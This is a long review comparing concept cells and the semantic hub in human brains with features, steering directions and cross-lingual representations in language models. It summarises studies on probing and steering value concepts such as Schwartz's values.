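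Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, extended the idea to objects. They used an image-recognition network to arrange 500 pictures on a map by visual similarity, then checked whether each neuron preferred one area of the map. They found that 89 of 874 neurons did. On average, the preferred area covered about five object categories. One picture of apples in an indoor scene was among the chairs on the map, and a neuron that responded to chairs also responded to it. If this is typical, a cell that seems to respond to a category may instead respond to visual features that members of the category share.

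Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study of faces showed each picture only once and counted any firing two standard deviations above the usual level as a response, so many responses could be false positives. Many faces inside a neuron's preferred area produced weak responses, and many outside it produced strong ones. Neurons that responded to a single person did so after 438 milliseconds on average, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga consider too late for visual perception. They also argue that people who look alike may be connected in other ways, which could explain the responses. Their example is a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to the films' star, Sylvester Stallone.

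The timing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a late response could still depend on how a face looks. False positives are also unlikely to explain all the results, since Cao and colleagues repeated their findings on objects in four experiments and confirmed them with new pictures. But visual similarity cannot explain why a neuron responds to both a face and a written name. The medial temporal lobe may well contain both kinds of cell. *A neural computational framework for face processing in the human temporal lobe* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes how visual areas represent a face's features across many neurons, and how the medial temporal lobe turns this into a code for identity that uses few neurons.

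Similar doubts apply to language models. A unit that is active whenever a text is about honesty might be responding to words like "truth" and "admit", or to the style of confessions. Researchers would need to test the unit on texts that describe honest acts in unusual wording, and on texts that describe dishonest acts in the wording usually used for honest ones.

### Recordings from the hub

*Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* comes closer to testing the hub itself, although it did not involve single neurons. Eight patients named line drawings while electrodes on the surface of the left anterior temporal lobe recorded voltages, each reflecting the activity of many neurons. The researchers trained decoders to tell from the voltages whether a drawing showed something animate, using a separate decoder for each of 160 overlapping 50-millisecond periods. They then tested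 every decoder on every period.

At every moment from about 200 milliseconds after a drawing appeared, some decoder could tell whether it showed an animate or an inanimate thing. But decoders that worked early soon failed, and different ones worked instead. The code became steadier over roughly the first half-second, after which most decoders worked for most of the remaining time. Towards the front of the lobe, a higher voltage mostly indicated an animate thing at 200 milliseconds and mostly an inanimate one by 800.

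A simulated hub-and-spoke network showed the same pattern. Its hub always distinguished animals from objects, but individual hub units behaved differently. Some responded to one category throughout, some did so only briefly, and others switched from one category to the other partway through. Anyone who recorded one of those units alone could have mistaken it for an animal detector or concluded that it had nothing to do with animals. The pattern did not appear in the network's outer layers or in simpler networks without a deep hub.

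These results suggest that looking for one cell per concept may be the wrong approach in the hub, because the meaning of one unit's activity depends on what the other units are doing. But the researchers tested only one broad distinction, and voltages at the surface can include signals from other regions. A code that changes across groups of neurons could also still contain some neurons with stable preferences.

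In a transformer, the closest parallel to this change over time is probably how a token's representation changes from layer to layer. A probe for honesty trained at layer 15 might therefore fail at layer 25, even if the information is readable at both layers.

### From neurons to features in AI models

The comparison with concept cells became popular in 2021, when Goh and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One of its artificial neurons responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and images of Spider-Man. Because CLIP treated words and pictures alike, a written label could easily make it misclassify an object. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod.

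Most neurons in language models are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to features, which they extract with sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature's activation very high, the model described itself as the bridge.

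That feature responds much as a concept cell does, but a concept cell is one neuron, whereas a feature's direction usually involves many of the numbers in the residual stream. Results with features therefore do not show that models store concepts in single neurons.

### Testing the comparison in 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) directly compared single neurons with directions. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and asked which apparent similarities to brains remain under stricter controls.

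The researchers first looked for the MLP neurons that responded most selectively to a concept such as Paris. In one representative model, the best neurons had a selectivity of about 6, meaning that their responses to the concept and to other text were about six standard deviations apart. When the researchers measured the same neurons on new text, selectivity fell to about 2. For several concepts, this lower figure was below the score the same search produced for made-up concepts. A search through so many neurons will always find some that fit the chosen examples by chance. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reduced this problem by finding responsive cells in one session and testing them with new pictures in another.

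Wu and colleagues also tested whether these neurons could control what the model wrote. When they clamped one of the most selective neurons (fixed its activity at a set value), the model's writing got worse but did not shift towards the concept. Adding a direction to the residual stream worked much better. They calculated this direction by subtracting the model's average activity on neutral sentences from its average activity on sentences about Paris. Adding it moved a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the story stayed fluent.

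To measure such effects, they paired each of 24 concepts with another, such as Paris with Tokyo. They checked how much steering towards Paris raised the probability of words linked to Paris relative to words linked to Tokyo. A concept passed only if steering towards its paired concept had the opposite effect and steering in random directions had neither effect.

The result depended on how strongly the researchers steered and at which layer. Many studies choose a fixed strength α and use it for every model. But the residual stream is longer, in the geometric sense, in some models than in others, so the same α can be a small push in one and a large push in another. Wu and colleagues made the strength a fixed fraction c of the stream's typical length ‖h‖ at that layer:

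h′ = h + c‖h‖d

Here d has length one. The effect first grew as c increased, then shrank as stronger steering disrupted the model's output.

To choose the layer and strength, they tried many combinations on some concepts and measured the effect on the rest. The table gives the share of concepts that passed in five Qwen3 models, first with a layer and strength chosen by hand, then with ones chosen this way.

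| Model size | Chosen by hand | Chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7 billion | 88% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 25% | 79% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 25% | 75% |

The hand-picked layer was two-thirds of the way through each model, but the procedure always selected one about four-fifths of the way through. Someone who tested only the earlier layer might have concluded that the larger models lacked usable directions for many concepts. A less careful method instead made steering appear to work better in larger models, but that trend disappeared when the researchers corrected the steering strength, the choice of layer or the way they measured the effect. They found no clear trend in either direction, although with only five models of this family they could not rule out a moderate increase. Steering had a reliable effect in the five largest models,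 all with 24 billion parameters or more.

Wu and colleagues ran three other tests. The most reliable result was that, in every model, a linear probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activity at its name. Every model also had neurons that tracked the size of numbers. In several model families, many of the neurons tuned to a particular size responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", a modest counterpart to a concept cell's response to both a picture and a name. But the kind of number neuron the researchers found depended on how they searched, because ranking neurons by how steadily their activity rose or fell with a number's size missed those that responded most to a middle value.

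In the last test, the researchers ablated the neurons that seemed most important for Chinese or for English, based on an estimate of how much each neuron affected the model's predictions. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons clearly harmed English more in only five. When the researchers ranked neurons in nine of the models by how active they were in each language, the Chinese result became less consistent and the English result more consistent. The neurons most active during talk of honesty could likewise differ from those the model relies on to understand it.

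Value concepts such as honesty are abstract, and abstract concepts were among the harder ones to steer. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people and 14.6 for cities, but only 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstract concepts. Animals are concrete, so abstractness cannot be the whole explanation. Each category also had only a few concepts, and the way they were paired may have affected the scores. Freedom was paired with justice, which is close to it in meaning, while piano was paired with dinosaur. Steering towards freedom may also make words about justice more likely, which would lower the score even if the model had a clear direction for freedom.

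## Do models represent the same meaning alike across languages, images and sound?

Prediction 1 was that a model with a hub would have consecutive layers in which the same meaning produces similar activity whether it is expressed in different languages, images or sound. Prediction 2 was that an intervention found using one form of input would also work on another. Most tests of these predictions have used ordinary concepts such as numbers, colours and sizes, though researchers have also steered values and refusal across languages (see later sections).

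### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) borrowed the term "semantic hub" from neuroscience in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. (They are not the Wu, Zhao and Chen who tested the 17 models.) They hypothesize that a language model maps English, Chinese, computer code, pictures and other inputs into one space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. In their account, the early layers map each input into this space, the middle layers work in it, and the final layers turn the result back into the right language or notation. The alternative is that a model keeps a separate region for each type of input.

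They tested the hypothesis with an inequality:

sim(E, C) > sim(E, C′)

E is the model's activity for an English sentence, C its activity for the Chinese translation, and C′ its activity for an unrelated Chinese sentence. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wu and colleagues compared two similarities because a single value is hard to interpret in a space with many dimensions.

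The study used 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs from professional translators and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English text, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mix of languages. In all four, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

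This test is weaker than the one Prediction 1 requires. C and C′ are both Chinese, so a model could pass even if every English sentence were closer to every other English sentence than to any Chinese one. Prediction 1 requires at least some layers where meaning affects similarity more than language does. The unrelated sentences were also chosen at random, so a model might pass by representing only the rough topic, whereas telling honesty from loyalty takes more precision.

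Another of their experiments made it harder for a model to succeed by matching topic alone. They compared models' representations of sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with those of a formal notation that records who sold what to whom. They then swapped the two names in the notation, which changes the meaning but not the words. Sentences were still closer to the correct notation than to the swapped version, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance. Value concepts often depend on who did what to whom, as in "Anna betrayed Tom" and "Tom betrayed Anna."

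### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

A model chooses its next token by multiplying the final vector by a large table, O, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(O h)

Here h is the residual stream after that layer. The result shows which tokens would be most probable if the model skipped the remaining layers.

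Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. At each layer, they compared the probability of the next Chinese word with that of its English translation. If the text meant "This paper is so hard to", they would compare the Chinese and English words for "write". In the early layers, neither word was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, and this lasted until layer 31, near the end of the model.

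Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern, with middle layers that were closer to Chinese when it processed English text. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, although it had passed the translation test. The tokens nearest to its middle layers were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. A shared representation therefore need not resemble the words of any language, and the logit lens cannot always decode it.

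### Numbers, code, pictures and sounds

The models represented "5+3" and "five plus three" similarly, which is unsurprising because they already have similar vectors for "5" and "five". But they also represented "5+3" more like "two plus six", which has the same value, than like expressions with other values.

When Llama-2 processed computer code, its middle layers often favoured an English word describing the code that came next. After a comma in a list of numbers, for example, they favoured "and" over the next token in the code. The final layers switched to the correct code.

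Wu and colleagues tested two models, LLaVA and Chameleon, on 1,000 photographs with captions. Both models represented a photograph more like its own caption than like other captions, although their training had not directly rewarded such a match. When LLaVA processed a patch of plain colour, the nearest word in its whole vocabulary was the name of that colour up to about a fifth of the time. Chameleon's activity for parts of a photograph matched the names of the objects there better than random names in only one middle layer, and that difference could be due to chance. An audio model, SALMONN, represented sounds more like their own labels, such as "duck quacking", than like mismatched labels.

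### Changing one form to affect another

Similar patterns could be a by-product of training that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also intervened in the shared space. Given "4=1+", a model normally writes "3". The researchers took the difference between its activity for the English words "three" and "two" and used it to alter the activity at the plus sign. With the intervention at its most effective strength, the model wrote "2" and then "+1" in over 90 per cent of 846 sums. The change to "2" is good evidence that English number words and numerals share a representation. The added "+1" is weaker evidence of any deeper change, because "4=1+2" needs another 1 to balance, however the 2 got there.

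They used the English words "start" and "end" to make Llama-2 write a code command with both a starting and an ending value instead of an ending value alone. This worked in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases. They also showed Chameleon images with two colours and replaced the model's activity for one colour with a vector built from the name of a third. At the best layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one more than 80 per cent of the time. If the intervention had simply made the new colour's name more likely, the model would not have named the untouched colour correctly. Animal names also shifted the audio model's judgement of whether a sound came from a mammal.

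The test closest to values concerned sentiment. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activity for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17, then added or subtracted it while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They repeated the test with the Spanish and Chinese words for good and bad. A classifier gave higher scores to more positive continuations.

| Text | Steering words | No steering | Towards bad | Towards good |
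|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Spanish | English | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| Chinese | English | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.179 |

These effects of steering across languages are small, although Wu and colleagues call the steering consistently successful. The biggest shift in the table was about as large as the standard deviation across ten runs, which was between 0.022 and 0.040. The English words moved the score in the intended direction each time, once by only 0.001, but the Chinese word for "good" made Chinese text more negative. The result was clearer in Llama-2, where English words lowered the score for Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097 and Spanish words hardly changed it.

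Prediction 2 therefore has good support for numbers, code and colours, and weaker support for sentiment. Even a strong result on sentiment would concern only valence. Making a Spanish review more positive doesn't show that the model represents honesty similarly in Spanish and English, or that it would be equally honest in both.

### Shared features in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for shared components in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from 30 million features, then traced which features influenced which others. In one study, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used features for smallness, opposites and largeness that were active in several languages, along with separate features that tracked the language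 of the answer.

The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. These results fit Prediction 2 well, although the swap to synonyms only began to work when the features were about four times as active as normal.

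Sharing was also incomplete. Of 27 features in the parts that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential features for all three. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with this method, and they describe their case studies as a biased sample.

To see how general the pattern was, they compared the features active anywhere in a paragraph with those active in its translation:

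overlap = features active in both / features active in either

Translations of the same paragraph shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was largest for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. If this trend continues in larger models, features for values may also become more widely shared across languages, but these comparisons did not test value concepts separately.

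### Is English the common language?

Researchers disagree about what the middle layers' apparent preference for English means. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) concludes from tests of open-ended writing that models reason in an English-centred way. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude's features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default for output. Their reason is that the shared feature for "large" acts more directly on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages.

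Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether English is necessary in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 90 and 20 per cent of the training text. For each feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)

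Each p is one language's share of the feature's activity, so H is highest when all five shares are equal. The average H rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. Another model, trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, showed the same rise and fall, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. The shared stage therefore does not depend on English. But models with only four layers did not show the pattern, so a shared stage may require a certain depth.

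The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with a method that learns the typical activity for each language, then estimates which language new activity most resembles. On the same activity, the logit lens gave far more weight to English, while the second method gave more weight to the language of the prompt. The two methods can disagree because the logit lens measures how close the activity is to producing a token, and the second method measures how close it is to a language's typical activity. Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which method better describes the model's internal computation, since nobody can observe the "true" internal language.

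*The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions that the logit lens is often unreliable in early layers, because training does not prepare those layers' activity for the model's final step. It also treats the lens's readings as evidence of what can be decoded from the model, not of what causes its behaviour.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) supports the view that English words in a model's middle layers may reflect its default output language rather than the translation of every idea into English. When the target language was Norwegian, the probability of common English words such as "the" rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 10 per cent through layer 23, then reached 38 per cent at layer 24 and 97 per cent at layer 33. Experiments that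 copied activity from one prompt into another showed much the same timing. The model seems to start with English and the Latin alphabet as defaults and switch to the required language later.

Shared layers can still preserve differences between languages. Bayazit and colleagues found that activity for different languages stayed separate in almost every layer of OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found traces of language families in a multilingual model, whose activity for Germanic languages better matched brain activity in native English speakers. Neither result rules out a shared code for meaning, because a pattern of activity can represent meaning along some directions and language along others. But a monitor that measured only the overall distance between two patterns could register a change of language as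 a change of meaning.

### Similar activity from different components

Two inputs can produce similar activity even if different parts of the model process them. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the same parts for pictures and text. They gave three models five tasks in both forms, such as counting the same objects in an image and in a list. For each task and form, they looked for a small set of attention heads and neurons that could reproduce more than 80 per cent of the model's performance.

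On average, the sets for pictures and text had only 18 per cent of their components in common. The researchers corrected for chance overlap and compared the stages of each task separately:

| Stage | Overlap between pictures and text | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the picture or text | close to zero | performance no better than with random components |
| Processing the question | 12% | little loss |
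| Producing the answer | 38% | little loss |

For the last two stages, the model often used different components to do nearly the same thing. By analogy, switching off the components that detect dishonesty in text might not stop a model from detecting it in screenshots.

Activity for pictures became more like activity for the matching text from layer to layer, but much of this happened in late layers, after the tokens following the picture had already used information from it. When Nikankin and colleagues copied picture activity from later layers into earlier ones, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between pictures and text. On a task of deciding whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral, accuracy rose by 2.1, 5.5 and 17.8 points in the three models. This suggests that the models could use the more text-like form of a picture,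 including for judgements related to valence, but normally produced it too late to benefit fully.

### Do separately trained models converge?

The semantic hub hypothesis is about how one model represents different inputs, whereas the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is about different models. It holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one model learned from pictures and another from text. The proposed reason is that pictures and text reflect the same world, and better models capture more of its structure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but argues that similarity also depends on the data researchers use for the comparison.

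*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity between models can rise with model size alone. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange a whole set of examples. For two unrelated models, its score grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples, so larger models look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

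To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recorded the scores that resulted. They then rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or zero if s is below t

The threshold t is a score that shuffled examples rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, tested on 1,024 pictures with text, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. The corrected scores did not rise steadily with model size.

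A different measure counts how many of each example's ten nearest neighbours are the same in two models. Unrelated models of any size would share only about 1 per cent of them (10/1,023). The correlation between this measure and the models' ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to one another, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

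*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting for the choice of best-matching layers can itself remove evidence of wider convergence, and it leaves the question open. The stronger hypothesis of wider convergence is therefore unproven, while the finding that models agree about which concepts are neighbours is fairly secure. Two models might both place honesty near sincerity, but this would not make a direction for honesty in one model usable in the other.

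*From Stories to Features* (2026) found a similar limit in three models. Each model's vector for a concept makes certain words more likely. The 20 words whose likelihood rose most overlapped by only 2.8 per cent between models, though this was above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. The relations between concepts were more similar across models than the words that express them.

Some similarity between models may come from their design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models had an average CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training had made the models less alike by this measure. The similarity that remained was strongest in the stages that process input and did not extend to the computation that leads to an answer.

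Agreement between models could also reflect which words occur together in their training text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related concepts formed clear groups in three of four models, but synonyms with very different wording did so in only one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models may converge on shared statistics without converging on reality. Several models could therefore agree perfectly in placing "honest" and "dishonest" close together, but still represent the contrast poorly.

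Even complete convergence between models would not show that any of them has a hub. Two models could arrange English sentences in the same way while each represented English and Chinese separately.

### How far the analogy with a hub goes

Models often share middle-layer activity between translations, even when the languages use different words and scripts. This counts against a strict distributed-only view, in which no stage serves all forms of input. It is less clear that pictures, sounds and languages all meet at the same stage, because translations were most alike in the middle layers, whereas pictures continued to become more like text in later ones. If other studies find the same difference within a single model, it would suggest several meeting points, as in Damasio's account, rather than a single hub.

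The shared stage is a range of layers, each with its own weights. Researchers have not shown that a language model keeps its shared concepts in a single set of units, the way the 2004 simulation did. The middle layers are a sensible place to look for a representation of honesty shared across many languages, but the weights that produce it may be in earlier layers, and different forms of input may rely on different weights.

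The stage is also not strictly amodal, because in many models it leans towards the main training language. This is easier to reconcile with Lambon Ralph's "transmodal" hub, where each part is influenced most by the spokes it connects to most strongly. For values, the lean could have practical effects. Wu and colleagues warn that a model might carry biases from its dominant language into the others and, in an extreme case, impose the same ideology on all of them. For example, a model asked in Chinese about loyalty might draw on associations it learned mostly from English.

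## Steering experiments: directions for values and emotions in models

Steering with the English words "Good" and "Bad" only slightly changed the tone of Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text. Other researchers have since looked for directions for named values, such as benevolence and power, and for emotions, such as desperation. They tested these directions with questionnaires, moral dilemmas and scenarios in which a model can cheat or blackmail someone. These experiments are more direct evidence about values than the work on numbers and colours, if each direction represents the value it is named after.

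### Finding a direction for a value

Many of these studies use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values that appear across cultures: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. The list does not include honesty. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Adjacent values, such as benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (care for all people and for nature), tend to be compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict.

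Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for a direction for each of the ten values, mainly in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 26,334 opening questions people had asked chatbots. Each model answered the questions once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritize a particular value. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value.

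For each answer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all its tokens. The value's vector at a given layer is the difference between two averages:

v = mean activity for answers that express the value − mean activity for answers that do not

They calculated this separately for the two conditions, so each value has an unprompted vector (they call it "intrinsic") and a prompted one.

Averaging over thousands of questions should cancel out much of what is unrelated to the value, but perhaps not all of it. In one published example, advice on how to get a higher salary counted as expressing achievement, while advice on how to stop measuring one's worth by productivity did not. These answers differ in their attitude to success, but they also differ in topic, since one is about careers and the other about rest. If questions about careers more often produce answers that express achievement,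 the vector will partly be a direction for careers.

### Gains by language

Han and colleagues tested the vectors on Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which the model rates on a six-point scale how much it resembles a described person. The table gives the gain averaged over the ten values in Qwen2.5-7B. All the vectors came from English text. The last two rows give the results for what remained of each vector after the researchers subtracted the part it shares with the other.

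| Steering vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 | +1.74 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 | +2.21 |
| Unprompted, remainder | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 | +0.47 |
| Prompted, remainder | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 | +1.62 |

The full vectors worked about as well in Spanish and French as in English. Their effect was weaker but still clear in Chinese and Korean. These gains are far larger than those for sentiment in Llama-3. They support Prediction 2, that an intervention found with one form of input will also work with another. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with the weakest effect in Korean.

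In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the unprompted vectors raised the English score by 0.80 but lowered the scores in all four other languages, by as much as 1.61 in Korean. A shared stage for values may therefore appear only in models above a certain size, as Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of two Claude models also suggested. None of these tests used pictures or sound, so they support the prediction only across languages.

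The results are less informative about Prediction 1, which concerns how similar the representations themselves are. A vector from English text would be unlikely to change answers in French unless the model used a similar direction in both languages. But Han and colleagues did not test whether the model's activity for benevolence in English is closer to its activity for benevolence in French than to its activity for another value in English.

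Both kinds of vector worked best in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer for almost every value was between 12 and 15 out of 28, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was between 11 and 14 out of 32. This fits the finding that translations are also most alike in the middle layers. The smallest model again differed, with its best layer ranging from the first to the last depending on the value.

The researchers chose the steering layer and strength using the same questionnaire that they used to measure the results, which can inflate the gains. They did exclude strengths that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by five points or more. When the model answered the questionnaire in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the average gain was only about one point. Scores also rose less for values on which the model already scored highly, so a small gain does not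 mean that the model lacks a clear direction for that value.

Probes trained on the same activity recognized very accurately whether an answer expressed a value, but their weights were not the best directions for steering a model toward that value. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the unprompted probes' weights raised scores by 1.72, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means at the same strength.

### Values a model expresses unprompted and values it is told to express

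The unprompted and prompted vectors for the same value point in partly the same direction. To see what each contributes alone, Han and colleagues removed from each vector the component that lies along the other. On the questionnaire, the unprompted vector then kept only about a quarter of its effect, while the prompted vector kept about three quarters. Most of the unprompted vector's effect therefore seems to come from the shared component, while prompting seems to add an effect of its own. When the model wrote free answers, however, each vector kept about half its effect.

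The separate parts also affect the model's wording. When steered towards achievement with the unprompted vector, the model often used words such as "work" and "project". With the prompted vector, it tended to use "achievement", "growth" and "goals", and its answers were less varied. Some neurons specific to unprompted achievement responded to passages about effort and setbacks, even when the passages didn't mention achievement. The prompted part also includes a tendency to follow instructions, whatever the value.

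In research on dispositions, the easiest way to study a model that values loyalty is to tell a model to value it, but a direction found that way will partly represent following instructions.

### Which neurons contribute

Han and colleagues next traced the vectors to individual MLP neurons. A value's two vectors define a plane in the residual stream space. They measured how much of each neuron's row of output weights lies in that plane and kept the top 15 per cent. They labelled a neuron "shared" if the part of its weights in the plane pointed within 30 degrees of the main axis common to both vectors. They labelled neurons within 30 degrees of the perpendicular axis as specific to unprompted or to prompted expression, depending on which way they pointed.

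Shared neurons were the largest group whichever thresholds the researchers used. The three groups would have been about the same size if the neurons had pointed in random directions within the plane. This is therefore good evidence that the two conditions overlap. Multiplying the activity of the shared neurons by seven raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 1.44 on average. The gain was 0.86 for neurons specific to prompted expression and 0.39 for those specific to unprompted expression.

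The value neurons were spread over the layers, and 5,663 shared neurons remained even when the researchers kept only the top 1 per cent. But a fixed percentage will always yield many neurons, even if a few of them account for most of the effect. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini describe what the passages that most activated each selected neuron had in common. Depending on the threshold, only 5.0 to 8.7 per cent of the neurons had descriptions related to values. Of these, one shared neuron for tradition responded to religious practice and cultural heritage, and one for security responded to risk and overloaded systems.

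Han and colleagues found no sign of a small set of neurons devoted to values, which partly supports Prediction 5, that specialization for value concepts is gradual. Most of the neurons that push the model towards a value seem to have other functions too. But the researchers amplified these neurons instead of ablating them, and did not measure how much each contributes to concepts unrelated to values. The evidence therefore shows that the contribution is widespread, but doesn't show whether it falls off gradually.

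Another paper uses the term "value neurons" for something unrelated to morality. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), "value" has its meaning from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. There the value of a situation s is the reward to expect from it:

V(s) = expected reward when the model continues from s

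The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so V is the model's chance of answering correctly. Xu and colleagues found that less than 1 per cent of the numbers in the residual stream were enough to predict it. When they set the top 1 per cent to zero in one of four early layers, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent. Zeroing a random 1 per cent left it at 74.6 per cent. On two tests of factual recall, zeroing the selected numbers in one of these layers changed accuracy by less than four points.

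These results suggest that expected reward is much more localized than anything Han and colleagues found for Schwartz's values. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they selected may overlap with those that have unusually large activations anyway. In any case, a model that is likely to succeed at a dishonest task could have a high expected reward, so these neurons don't show where a model represents honesty.

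### How the values are arranged

A hub should encode which values are alike, so the vectors for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle should be similar. Han and colleagues reduced the shared axes for the ten values to two dimensions, then rotated and scaled the result to fit the circle as closely as possible. They scored the fit, with 1 being perfect, for both the ten values and the four broad groups into which Schwartz sorts them.

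| Model | Four groups | Four groups, random directions | Ten values | Ten values, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The researchers describe the fit for the four groups as strong, but random directions also fit four points fairly well. For the ten separate values, only Qwen2.5-7B did noticeably better than random directions. All three models did better with the correct value labels than with shuffled ones. Taken alone, this is modest evidence that the models reproduce the circle.

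Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, provide stronger evidence. They used a finer version of the theory with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next, so that the predicted similarity of two values is

similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them)

Before the instruction training that turns Qwen3.5-9B into an assistant, vectors from a method much like Han and colleagues' had a rank correlation of 0.46 with these predictions, and vectors from the best method had a correlation of 0.51. After that training, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33.

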